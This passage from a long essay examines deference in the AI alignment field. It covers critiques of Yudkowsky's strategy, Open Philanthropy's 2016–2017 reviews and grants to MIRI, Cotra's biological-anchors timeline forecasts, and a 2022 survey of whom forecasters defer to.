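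This is one person's memory of his motives nine years earlier, and he has since come to favour a different strategy, which may colour his memory. It is still valuable evidence, because researchers rarely admit to having chosen their subject this way and he gains nothing obvious by saying it.

In passing, Benson-Tilsen had called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk of extinction from AI. Wei Dai objected. Dai had originated one of the decision theories that MIRI developed, so he knew the subject as well as almost anyone. He listed five mistakes of Yudkowsky's:

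- He had set out to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to join the race.
- He had thought a small team could win that race even while it carried the extra burden of making its AI safe.
- He had expected problems to yield too quickly, including decision theory, which is still unsolved some 16 years later.
- He had written in a highly confident style and had not pushed back when people deferred to him too much.
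- He had concentrated on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI, and neglected many others.

Dai said these had seemed like obvious mistakes at the time, and that he had written against them. He argued that anyone planning to spend a career on the problem could have studied such questions first and had no need to defer.

Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take a career, and that he had been very young when he started. Between 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. He also thought Dai was using the wrong comparison, and that Yudkowsky should be measured against a world without his writings, which had drawn many people to the problem. He added that a person could be the best available strategist and still receive too much deference. Dai answered that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions, but that people had wrongly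 inferred he was also good at choosing a direction.

Dai then asked what had caused the deference. Benson-Tilsen agreed that youth and a natural wish to conform to one's group were causes, but said that being paid by MIRI had made him feel more obliged to think for himself. By this time he was exasperated, believing that Dai kept attributing to him a defence of deference that he had never made. He banned Dai from commenting on his posts, though he later withdrew his harshest description of Dai's reading. Other readers thought that Dai had raised a fair point.

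The leaders later admitted that progress had been much too slow, which supports Dai's third point. The last point is still in dispute. The claim that the mistakes were obvious is harder to judge. At least one well-informed person saw them, so seeing them did not require hindsight. But a young researcher in 2010 would have met many confident critics of Yudkowsky, most of whom thought that AI posed no danger at all, and would have faced the novice's problem of working out that Dai was the one to listen to.

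### With and without the deference

The case for this deference is that without it the problem might have had no researchers. Good and Wiener had stated the worry decades earlier, but despite their reputations, no field formed until people read Yudkowsky and trusted him enough to change careers. Taylor, for example, would otherwise have gone to Google. An outside review, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, described MIRI's mathematics as work that academics were unlikely to produce. Trust also kept people working on problems that yielded little for years.

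But somebody would probably have taken up alignment eventually. Machine learning improved quickly after 2012 and the danger became easier to imagine, so deference to Yudkowsky may have only started the field about ten years earlier. How much good the early start did is also unclear. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers suspected that its main effect was to draw talented young people into building AI. Benson-Tilsen asked who could have predicted that in 2006 or 2010. He was told that Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction to a 2010 LessWrong post had made the post famous, which should have taught people that calling an idea dangerous can make it attractive.

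The drawback was that the first researchers' approaches were likely to succeed or fail together. Hypothetically, if ten researchers each try a different approach, and each approach has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40 per cent. If all ten work on the same approach, they have to raise its chance from 5 to 40 per cent to do as well. MIRI studied several problems and intended its software project to be a new approach, but Soares described the project as closely continuous with agent foundations. Both relied on there being enough time to develop a theory before powerful AI arrived by other means. Neither concentrated on neural networks, the technology that then advanced fastest, and both lost favour when the leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner.

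Benson-Tilsen's complaint about persuasion is more doubtful. MIRI did some public outreach, including an annual conference that it ran for years. Soares said in 2018 that MIRI left outreach to others because most activity motivated by advanced AI was already outreach of some kind. Most of MIRI's own outreach, however, was to people who might do technical work. Its leaders' surprise at the public's reaction in 2023 suggests that they had assumed ordinary people would not listen and had not tested this much. It is unclear whether the public would have listened in 2013, when MIRI could not point to ChatGPT as an example.

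Deference on research priorities also weakened before the leaders gave up. Richard Ngo, in *What just happened?*, describes how a more practical and experimental approach spread, mainly through Christiano's writings, and by 2018 Soares himself was praising Christiano as a top researcher on the core problems. So one person's judgement could steer nearly the whole field only during roughly the decade before 2015. The field was so small then that the most likely alternative to working on a badly chosen problem was often no alignment research at all.

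Benson-Tilsen's remedy would have been easy to adopt even then. A researcher who said "I work on this because Yudkowsky does" could have gone on doing the same mathematics, and newcomers would have known that they were hearing one opinion instead of twelve. But the honest answer sounds weak in a job interview or a grant application, where the longer explanation about reflective agents would have sounded like expertise.

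## Outside reviews of MIRI, 2012 to 2017

The most serious outside attempts to judge MIRI's work came from people deciding whether to give it money. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was looking into MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, by 2011. GiveWell (2011) published an exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Tallinn quoted a Google AI developer who had told a conference that anyone building AI should listen to Yudkowsky. Tallinn hoped for practical tools, such as hidden tripwires that would shut down an AI system if it behaved unexpectedly, but admitted that it was hard to say so far in advance what such tools were worth. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. In a post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject,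 but that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012, Karnofsky set out his full case to the institute's supporters on LessWrong. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute's claims about its work were wrong and badly argued, and that the work might make a catastrophe more likely. He also doubted that its staff and structure suited the task. Some supporters thought that even a small chance of the institute being right justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected this, and noted that the institute's own representatives asked for support only if it had strong arguments and was effective.

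The critique was so long that a reader reposted one part separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In that part, Karnofsky distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI. Google Maps, an example of a tool, plans routes far better than he could, but it only shows the user a route and does not pursue a goal of its own. He thought the institute had neglected the possibility that advanced AI would work this way. The objection is weaker now that companies build language models into agents that act with little supervision, but it was reasonable to ask for an answer in 2012.

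Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft and said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment below *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that comprehensive changes were under way. His comment suggests that some of the reform had begun before the critique. The next year the institute, which had previously concentrated on writing and on reaching influential people, changed its name to MIRI and made technical research its main activity. MIRI now had papers that an outsider could ask specialists to read.

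Karnofsky argued mainly from substance in 2012, but he later said that the "most important data point" had been MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise, a remark Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*. In Goldman's terms, he was relying on other experts' appraisals. Hardly any expert had examined MIRI's work by then, so the missing endorsements were weak evidence about its quality. Ngo thinks prestige misled Karnofsky for eight years. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 but began funding work on AI risk only in 2015, after prominent people had praised Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Ngo's judgment is a little harsh, because a donor who ignores small groups with alarming theories and few endorsements will usually be right, and Karnofsky did keep talking to MIRI.

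### Five papers and a hundred hours

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures that became the largest early funder of alignment research. Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to fund MIRI, and it published a long account of how it decided because other donors had found MIRI as hard to assess as it did.

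MIRI submitted five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy, all from the agent foundations agenda. Four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't been proved, and the fifth was about computer systems that can reason reliably about systems like themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what another hire would add. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its reviewers, might have helped write.

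Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Each of the first four papers went to two of them. Open Philanthropy also hired eight anonymous outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It struggled to find anyone with the right background for the paper on self-reasoning systems, so that paper had only one outside reviewer. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought this research mattered. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to compare impressions.

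*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints an email that sets out different jobs for the two groups of reviewers. The outsiders were to judge whether the papers were well argued, new, difficult and significant for the study of reasoning. The advisers were to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more of them would reduce the danger from AI. This division was sensible, because a professor of computer science can judge a proof without having a view on AI risk. It also left the question of priorities to just four people and Dewey.

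Both groups thought most of the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on self-reasoning systems. Its outside reviewer found it impressive and thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in about one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

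The comparison was unflattering because MIRI employed several researchers and spent nearly $2 million a year. But the reviewers assessed only a selection of its work, including one draft paper and one result that nobody had written up.

The reviewing worked well on narrow technical questions. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof of a paper on forecasting when results arrive late, and suspected that considerable effort could repair them. Jessica Taylor, a co-author, published clarifications, and MIRI updated the paper. The same reviewer asked why the paper did not use a simple standard method, which averages several forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares answered that the paper contains an example in which fair coin flips wrongly lead this method to near certainty.

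Reviewers found it harder to judge the significance of the results. One wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", then cautioned that this was based on a quick look at the papers and shouldn't be taken too seriously. Another said that the importance of a result was largely subjective and that others might feel differently. The Royal Society's referees also had trouble judging the significance of Pearson's algebra in 1903.

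### Why Open Philanthropy still paid

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, which was still MIRI's largest grant to date (MIRI 2016). It admitted that one could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and that it had picked the amount that best signalled its attitude.

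Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money mainly because it doubted its own verdict. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and Open Philanthropy could find few people clearly qualified to judge the results. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, perhaps because he understood it best. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI would bring more people and more varied approaches into the field, and wanted to reward it for describing the alignment problem early. A small part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

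Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI made qualified reviewers scarcer. It thought MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of communicating had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI.

### Predicting an unimpressed reviewer

When it announced the result, MIRI described the reviews as generally negative and most of the criticisms as reasonable. But before the reviews began, it had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

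Soares published the probabilities he had sent beforehand. For each paper he estimated the chance that outside reviewers would think it good, bad or middling.

| Paper | Chance Soares gave of a "good" outside verdict | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reasoning systems (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 10% | technically impressive |
| Probabilities that respect logic | 20% | not very impressed |
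| Forecasts with late results | 8% | little new, with gaps in the proof |
| A theory of approximation (Vadim Kosoy) | 25% | very mixed |

He was right about the general tone but wrong about which paper would do best. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. So the reviews contained some information MIRI had not foreseen.

If MIRI's general claim was true, though, a donor can learn very little from a bad review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer would be unimpressed 90 per cent of the time if MIRI had achieved nothing and 80 per cent of the time if it had achieved a lot. One unimpressed reviewer would then shift the odds against MIRI by only nine to eight. Twelve would shift them by about four to one if their mistakes were independent, but all twelve could have missed the same background, which would make their combined evidence much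 weaker. One impressed reviewer would shift the odds two to one in MIRI's favour. The real ratio can't be worked out from Soares's figures, because he estimated only how reviewers would react to work he believed in, not how they would react to worthless work.

The reviewers might have missed something about two of the papers, which took opposite approaches to the same problem. One assigns probabilities that respect logic, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1, while the other assigns probabilities that respect observed patterns, such as the frequencies of the digits of π. Soares agreed that neither was compelling alone. MIRI was interested because the simple methods for the two tasks did not fit together, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction, its best-known result. Logical induction was the fifth item in the review,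 but MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey assessed it. MIRI was therefore partly to blame for the other reviewers judging the two papers without seeing the result they led to.

In a note written before the review, Yudkowsky went further. He expected ideas that would really help with safety to have cores so simple that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think anyone could have had them. He thought a difficult proof usually meant that MIRI was still flailing around. Sturtevant's genetic map gives this view some support, since it also came from a simple idea, but anyone could check that idea by counting flies. If Yudkowsky was right, a reader can't learn much from how impressive a paper is, and MIRI had not offered another test that an outsider could apply in 2016. Soares hoped that people could judge MIRI's mathematical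 intuitions more objectively later, as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to.

MIRI deserves some credit for making the prediction in advance, since an excuse made up afterwards would have carried no weight. The prediction is a weaker defense against Dewey than against the professors, because after 100 hours and many conversations with MIRI's staff, lack of time could not fully explain his doubts. Soares thought he and the advisers disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without understanding how it reasons, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Refereeing papers on mathematical logic could not have answered either question.

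### Dewey's 10 per cent

Dewey (2017) gave his own reasons the following summer in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He estimated a 20 per cent chance that this part of MIRI's research, if it reached maturity while others did little alignment work, would significantly help people build aligned AI. After allowing for alignment work by others, he lowered the estimate to about 10 per cent, which he considered the relevant figure for decisions. He thought the most promising alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, an approach he took largely from Christiano.

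Dewey had one argument that did not depend on anyone's opinion. MIRI wanted a complete description of good reasoning derived from axioms. Such descriptions already existed for some idealised agents, but Dewey had found no case where anyone had used one to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. If the approach was going to work on advanced AI, he expected early versions to be of some use on current AI. He said that a successful attempt to use it this way would be most likely to change his mind.

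Even after 100 hours of study, he relied on other people's judgment for much of the rest, and said so. He lowered his estimate because AI researchers lacked enthusiasm, and his advisers' assessment was probably his most important evidence for this. He raised it because of MIRI's own confidence, since he considered its staff thoughtful and thought it would be wrong to put the chance that they were nearer the truth as low as 1 per cent.

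He also noticed that he interpreted experts' lack of enthusiasm differently in different cases. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, but he still thought it a very significant step forward, mostly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously told him so. He blamed the wider indifference on poor communication and on MIRI's position outside academia. He did not explain the lack of enthusiasm for MIRI's work on reasoning the same way, because the reviewers had described those papers accurately and AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed. This is a fair argument, but his conclusions depended heavily on which few experts he happened to trust.

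Soares replied that Dewey had summarised MIRI's case decently. He compared the mistakes he feared to a small decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any system reasoning about the real world has to cope with it, he wrote, not because MIRI foresaw one particular accident.

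Other replies were about who had reviewed whom. One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise easily and that MIRI would face many of the same problems. The discussion also covered the four advisers, who all had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted comparable sceptics when it made a much larger grant to OpenAI, where two of the four advisers worked.

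This is the most damaging criticism of the 2016 review. The Royal Society at least chose one referee from each school for Fisher's paper. A defender replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. The critic then listed at least eight other people who wrote on MIRI's research forum, three of whom had since joined its staff. Almost everyone who understood agent foundations well enough to review it either was committed to it or had left it for something else. Open Philanthropy could have chosen a balanced panel, but few neutral experts were available.

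### The 2017 grant

Dewey wrote in his essay that he thought MIRI was about the right size and that he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the first grant and not far below the sum Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016.

Open Philanthropy's decision to make a large grant to MIRI was largely due to one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. It did not name the reviewer, but said that they were interested in AI safety and that at least one of its close advisers, and the machine learning community generally, considered them outstanding. It had not previously found anyone who met these criteria to a similar extent and was as excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisers' views still left it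 sceptical. It also said that because it had by now made several other grants in the area, a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

There is a good case that this was a response to evidence. Only two people had assessed logical induction in the first review, and it was stronger than the papers that had disappointed everyone else. The new reviewer had no obvious reason to flatter MIRI and came from a community that mostly ignored it. By MIRI's own account of how reviewers behave, such enthusiasm should be rare and therefore informative. Open Philanthropy had become more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, but did not claim that it would probably work. One well-informed enthusiast can reasonably support a claim that modest.

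But two of the three criteria were about reputation, and the announcement gave none of the reviewer's reasons. An equally enthusiastic review from an unknown lecturer would presumably not have had the same effect. Huber and colleagues' experiment with a Nobel laureate's name showed how much a name can change a judgement. A funder that keeps asking experts will also eventually find an enthusiast. If each of 13 experts has a 5 per cent chance of being excited by a programme that leads nowhere, the chance that at least one is excited is about 49 per cent.

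Open Philanthropy deferred to status in deciding whose opinion to count, then changed its mind because of what that person thought. A funder that cannot judge the work has few other options, though Open Philanthropy could have published the reasons or asked two or three more people of similar standing to read the same paper. In 2016 it had planned to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, when MIRI would probably need a stronger case that was easier to evaluate. It made the new grant before then. In November 2018, with about two years of the money still to come, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private, which made such a case much harder to present.

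Ngo is more cynical and thinks Open Philanthropy matched its grants to conventional prestige. In *What just happened?* he points out that a Berkeley centre led by the well-known computer scientist Stuart Russell received about ten times as much as MIRI's first grant, and that in 2017 about $10 million went to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. The pattern is real, but grants also depend on how much an organisation can use, and MIRI's 2017 grant was meant to cover about half of its budget. Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, also says that the first grant was to a significant extent a participation grant, whereas Open Philanthropy had written that this reasoning would not justify the full amount. Wei Dai objected to Ngo's argument because he thought more money in 2016 would have paid for MIRI's plan to build a powerful AI with a small team, which he considered reckless.

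### The reviewers in hindsight

The advisers' clearest judgement was conditional on transformative AI arriving through deep learning within 20 years. Ten years later, that seems to be what is happening. Ngo regrets the direction the field took, but he writes in *What just happened?* that AI developers are now much closer to general AI without having learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

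The research has also had little visible use in such systems, as the advisers expected. An early contributor to MIRI's work on cooperation between programs, replying to Ngo, called agent foundations an extremely fun field without much connection to the AIs that companies are developing now. This is good evidence, because people rarely play down their own results. In 2020 MIRI gave up the research push it began in 2017, but this is weaker evidence, because the reason MIRI gave was slow progress on that newer work, which the reviewers had not seen.

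In 2016, Soares agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He disagreed with the advisers about how dangerous that would be, and the success of deep learning does not show who was right. Developers did adopt the approach Dewey preferred, at least in outline, and now routinely train language models on human feedback. It is still unclear whether that will keep much more capable systems safe, and Dewey's 10 per cent depended on the answer.

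Two of the four people Open Philanthropy relied on also helped make their forecast about which research would matter come true. They went on to build the main alternative to MIRI's research. Amodei led the work at OpenAI that scaled up its language models to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their careers don't make their reviews of MIRI's papers wrong, and the professors, who had no such stake, were no more impressed.

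## Whose AI timelines people adopted

Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought MIRI's work especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, so their verdict depended partly on a forecast. Judgments of much other alignment research depend on such forecasts too. Someone who expects powerful AI in forty years has time to start with the foundations, while someone who expects it in five will probably study the systems that companies already have. Yet few people have worked out their own AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some level of general capability. Timelines also seem to be the only subject on which anyone has counted whom people in the field defer to.

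### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted the best-known forecast of the early 2020s as a long draft report in September 2020. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, doubling the economy in about two and a half years instead of 25.

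Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and when a developer could afford it. Nobody knew the first figure, so she used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, the main ones started from the computing power of a human brain, with different assumptions about whether an AI system could learn from tasks lasting seconds or would need practice at tasks lasting weeks or years. A more extreme anchor added up the computation in the brains of all the animals in evolutionary history. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors, then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

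Cotra's median was about 2050, with a 10 per cent chance by about 2032 and a 60 per cent chance by about 2064. Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022), she moved the median to 2040 and put the chance by 2036 at 35 per cent. Her main reason was that she had originally pictured a system that could do nearly all the work of a human scientist, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to such a system. She also warned that her numbers were volatile.

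When people pass on a forecast, they tend to repeat the median and lose the rest. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) gave Cotra's new median in its title. A reader suggested adding that Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at about 15 per cent, because people might otherwise conclude that they were safe until 2040.

### Whom 91 people deferred to

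In October 2022, Sam Clarke complained in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* that people often quoted a date for powerful AI but seldom explained how they had arrived at it. He suspected that people were treating one another's dates as independent judgements, when all of them might come from the same ten or so people. He feared that this would make the community overconfident, and that groups of friends would settle on similar dates for no good reason.

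At the suggestion of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with short timelines, Clarke attached a survey asking whom people deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Respondents could name themselves. Ninety-one users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a related discussion site, replied. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that respondents named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, each named about twice as often as any of the remaining people. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the general picture.

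Because some of these people think alike, Clarke and McCaffary also grouped the answers. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report into an "Open Philanthropy" cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI into another, and left Kokotajlo on his own. Given the proportions above, the first cluster received at least about twice as many mentions as the second. So by 2022, people who adopted someone else's timelines took them much more often from the circle around Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, than from Yudkowsky, who founded the field.

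The respondents were self-selected, so they may not be representative even of the two forums' users. Clarke and McCaffary did not ask how much weight respondents gave each person, so the results do not distinguish someone who followed Cotra completely from someone who leaned slightly towards her. They also admitted that the line between deferring and having one's own view is vague, because nobody has said how much someone must check a borrowed opinion before it counts as an independent impression.

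Readers suspected that the true amount of deference was higher. One was surprised that so many people claimed a view of their own, and guessed that these people were keener to respond because having your own view is "cool". Another thought that even anonymous respondents might avoid admitting to themselves that they had no view. Some of the less popular names on the list were probably deferring to the popular ones too. These are only suspicions, but they all imply more deference, so the count for "myself" is best read as an upper limit.

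### What ten forecasts are worth

Clarke's worry about double counting can be put into numbers. Suppose that n forecasts are equally accurate on average, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of the n forecasts then has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single one, so together they are worth this many independent forecasts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ten forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, a figure invented for illustration, they are worth 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2, independent forecasts. If one forecast is typically wrong by ten years, the average of ten independent ones would typically be wrong by about three years, but the average of these ten would be wrong by about nine. Asking more people hardly helps, because even a thousand forecasts with the same correlation would be worth less than 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3,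 the original ten would be worth 2.7.

Nobody seems to have measured the real correlation, but Cotra's report shows one way it arises. She estimated how fast algorithms improve mainly from one study of image recognition and Christiano's summary of an older study. Anyone who named Cotra first and Christiano second was therefore counting Christiano's opinion on that point twice.

An exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute came closer to collecting separate opinions. The philosopher Toby Ord described it in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In 2017 eight of the institute's staff, including Ord, each drew a curve showing how likely they thought human-level AI was by each date, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five of the eight fell within three years of each other. They may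 have agreed because of the evidence, or because they had already converged after years of talking about the subject. A single "Oxford view" would have hidden the 55-year spread between the earliest and latest medians.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

People adopt others' estimates of AI's danger as well as their timelines, and Yudkowsky influenced views of the danger more than his place in the survey suggests. In June 2022, soon after Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel focused mostly on Yudkowsky's track record, the kind of evidence Goldman trusted most, rather than on the arguments about AI.

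In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and that this would probably cause human extinction. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power finding some deep insights and writing a program that could improve itself. He thought the resulting jump could plausibly increase economic output by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated content, and his view fits later developments much better.

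Garfinkel's other examples were more disputable. He thought, for instance, that Yudkowsky's argument in the early 2010s for expecting an AI disaster had important gaps and did not justify the roughly 50 per cent chance that Yudkowsky remembers assigning to one. He also complained that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken these mistakes into account.

He called the examples cherry-picked, and a fuller survey would surely have made Yudkowsky's record look better. In later reflections below *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he conceded that he had not shown how to weigh the failures against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and role in inventing it. He said he might drop an example about a theorem on rational choice, but he stood by the charge that Yudkowsky was overconfident. He rejected a comparison between Yudkowsky's early views and a silly school essay, since few 20-year-olds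 found an organisation to avert a catastrophe they expect within ten years. He added that being first to an idea is weak evidence of being well calibrated about it, because overconfidence can also lead someone to adopt an idea early.

The main critical reply came from another alignment researcher, who agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident but thought Garfinkel was judging him by the wrong standard. The researcher argued that people with original ideas will have mixed records, and that most others look better only because they never made a large claim. The point of deferring, in this researcher's view, is to learn which ideas to take seriously, and the community's movement towards Yudkowsky's views over a decade mattered more than any list of his mistakes. Garfinkel answered that everyone already took the danger seriously, and that it now mattered whether the chance of everybody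 dying soon was 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

Garfinkel is right about the number, and his critic is largely right about the ideas. A person can be good at identifying what deserves study but bad at estimating how likely it is. As the critic also noticed, judging people by their track records favours those who say little or repeat the group's adjusted opinion, so a community that relied strictly on track records could end up deferring to people who were themselves deferring to others. But the community's movement towards Yudkowsky is poor evidence that he was right, because deference to him would have produced some of it even if he was wrong.

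### The copied dates in December 2026

Cotra's forecast of 2050 now looks much too late, because AI has advanced much faster than it implied. The forecast can't be shown to be wrong yet, since the tenfold speedup in economic growth it predicted has not happened. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment.

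Most of Cotra's framework has held up. Astral Codex Ten credits her with roughly predicting the growth in spending on data centres and the fall in the price of computation. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year but which improved by about 200 per cent. The study she relied on had tracked an easy image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the simple improvements. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she predicted that "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew about 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 model that built on Cotra's, it gave 2030.

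Cotra had said that she had done very little research on algorithms and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. At least one critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, noticed this. But someone who had only heard "Ajeya thinks 2050" got a forecast that depended on the report's weakest estimate, without her warning about it.

Kokotajlo told everyone who asked about timelines to start with Cotra's report, but he also went through her spreadsheet, changed each number he disagreed with, and got a median of around 2030. In Goldman's terms, he had examined her reasons critically, so listeners could learn something from his agreement with her method and more from his disagreement with her date. Yudkowsky, however, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that if the same framework gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, people must be starting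 from an intuition and then looking for numbers to match. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. The model's detailed structure was useful in any case, because it let others find the mistake afterwards.

Yudkowsky told Cotra in 2021 that her timelines were too long, and he was right. But he had expected someone to find a new approach before the existing one succeeded, and so far the existing one has succeeded without it. He says he does not make timeline forecasts, but in 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030.

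People who deferred to Cotra would have been further off had they chosen whom to trust by credentials or general forecasting skill, the usual signs of expertise. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post recalled that she had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on political and economic questions, predicted in 2022 that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Todd's review of the past 18 months found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI researchers had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one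 in September 2026.

Cotra has continued to be surprised by AI progress. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI systems would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

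People are now most likely to copy the timelines of Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* (2025) became very well known. Their dates have also moved quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a more advanced milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down. That milestone is reached when AI systems doing research without humans would be worth more to a company than the best human researchers working without AI.

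The main reason for this change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, where Cotra now works. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as METR's figures imply at less than 4 per cent. The forecasters checked the new date with several simple calculations, so they were not just repeating METR. But they all relied on its uncertain estimate, so a newcomer who hears "2027" from each of them is not hearing independent forecasts.

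### What rested on the dates

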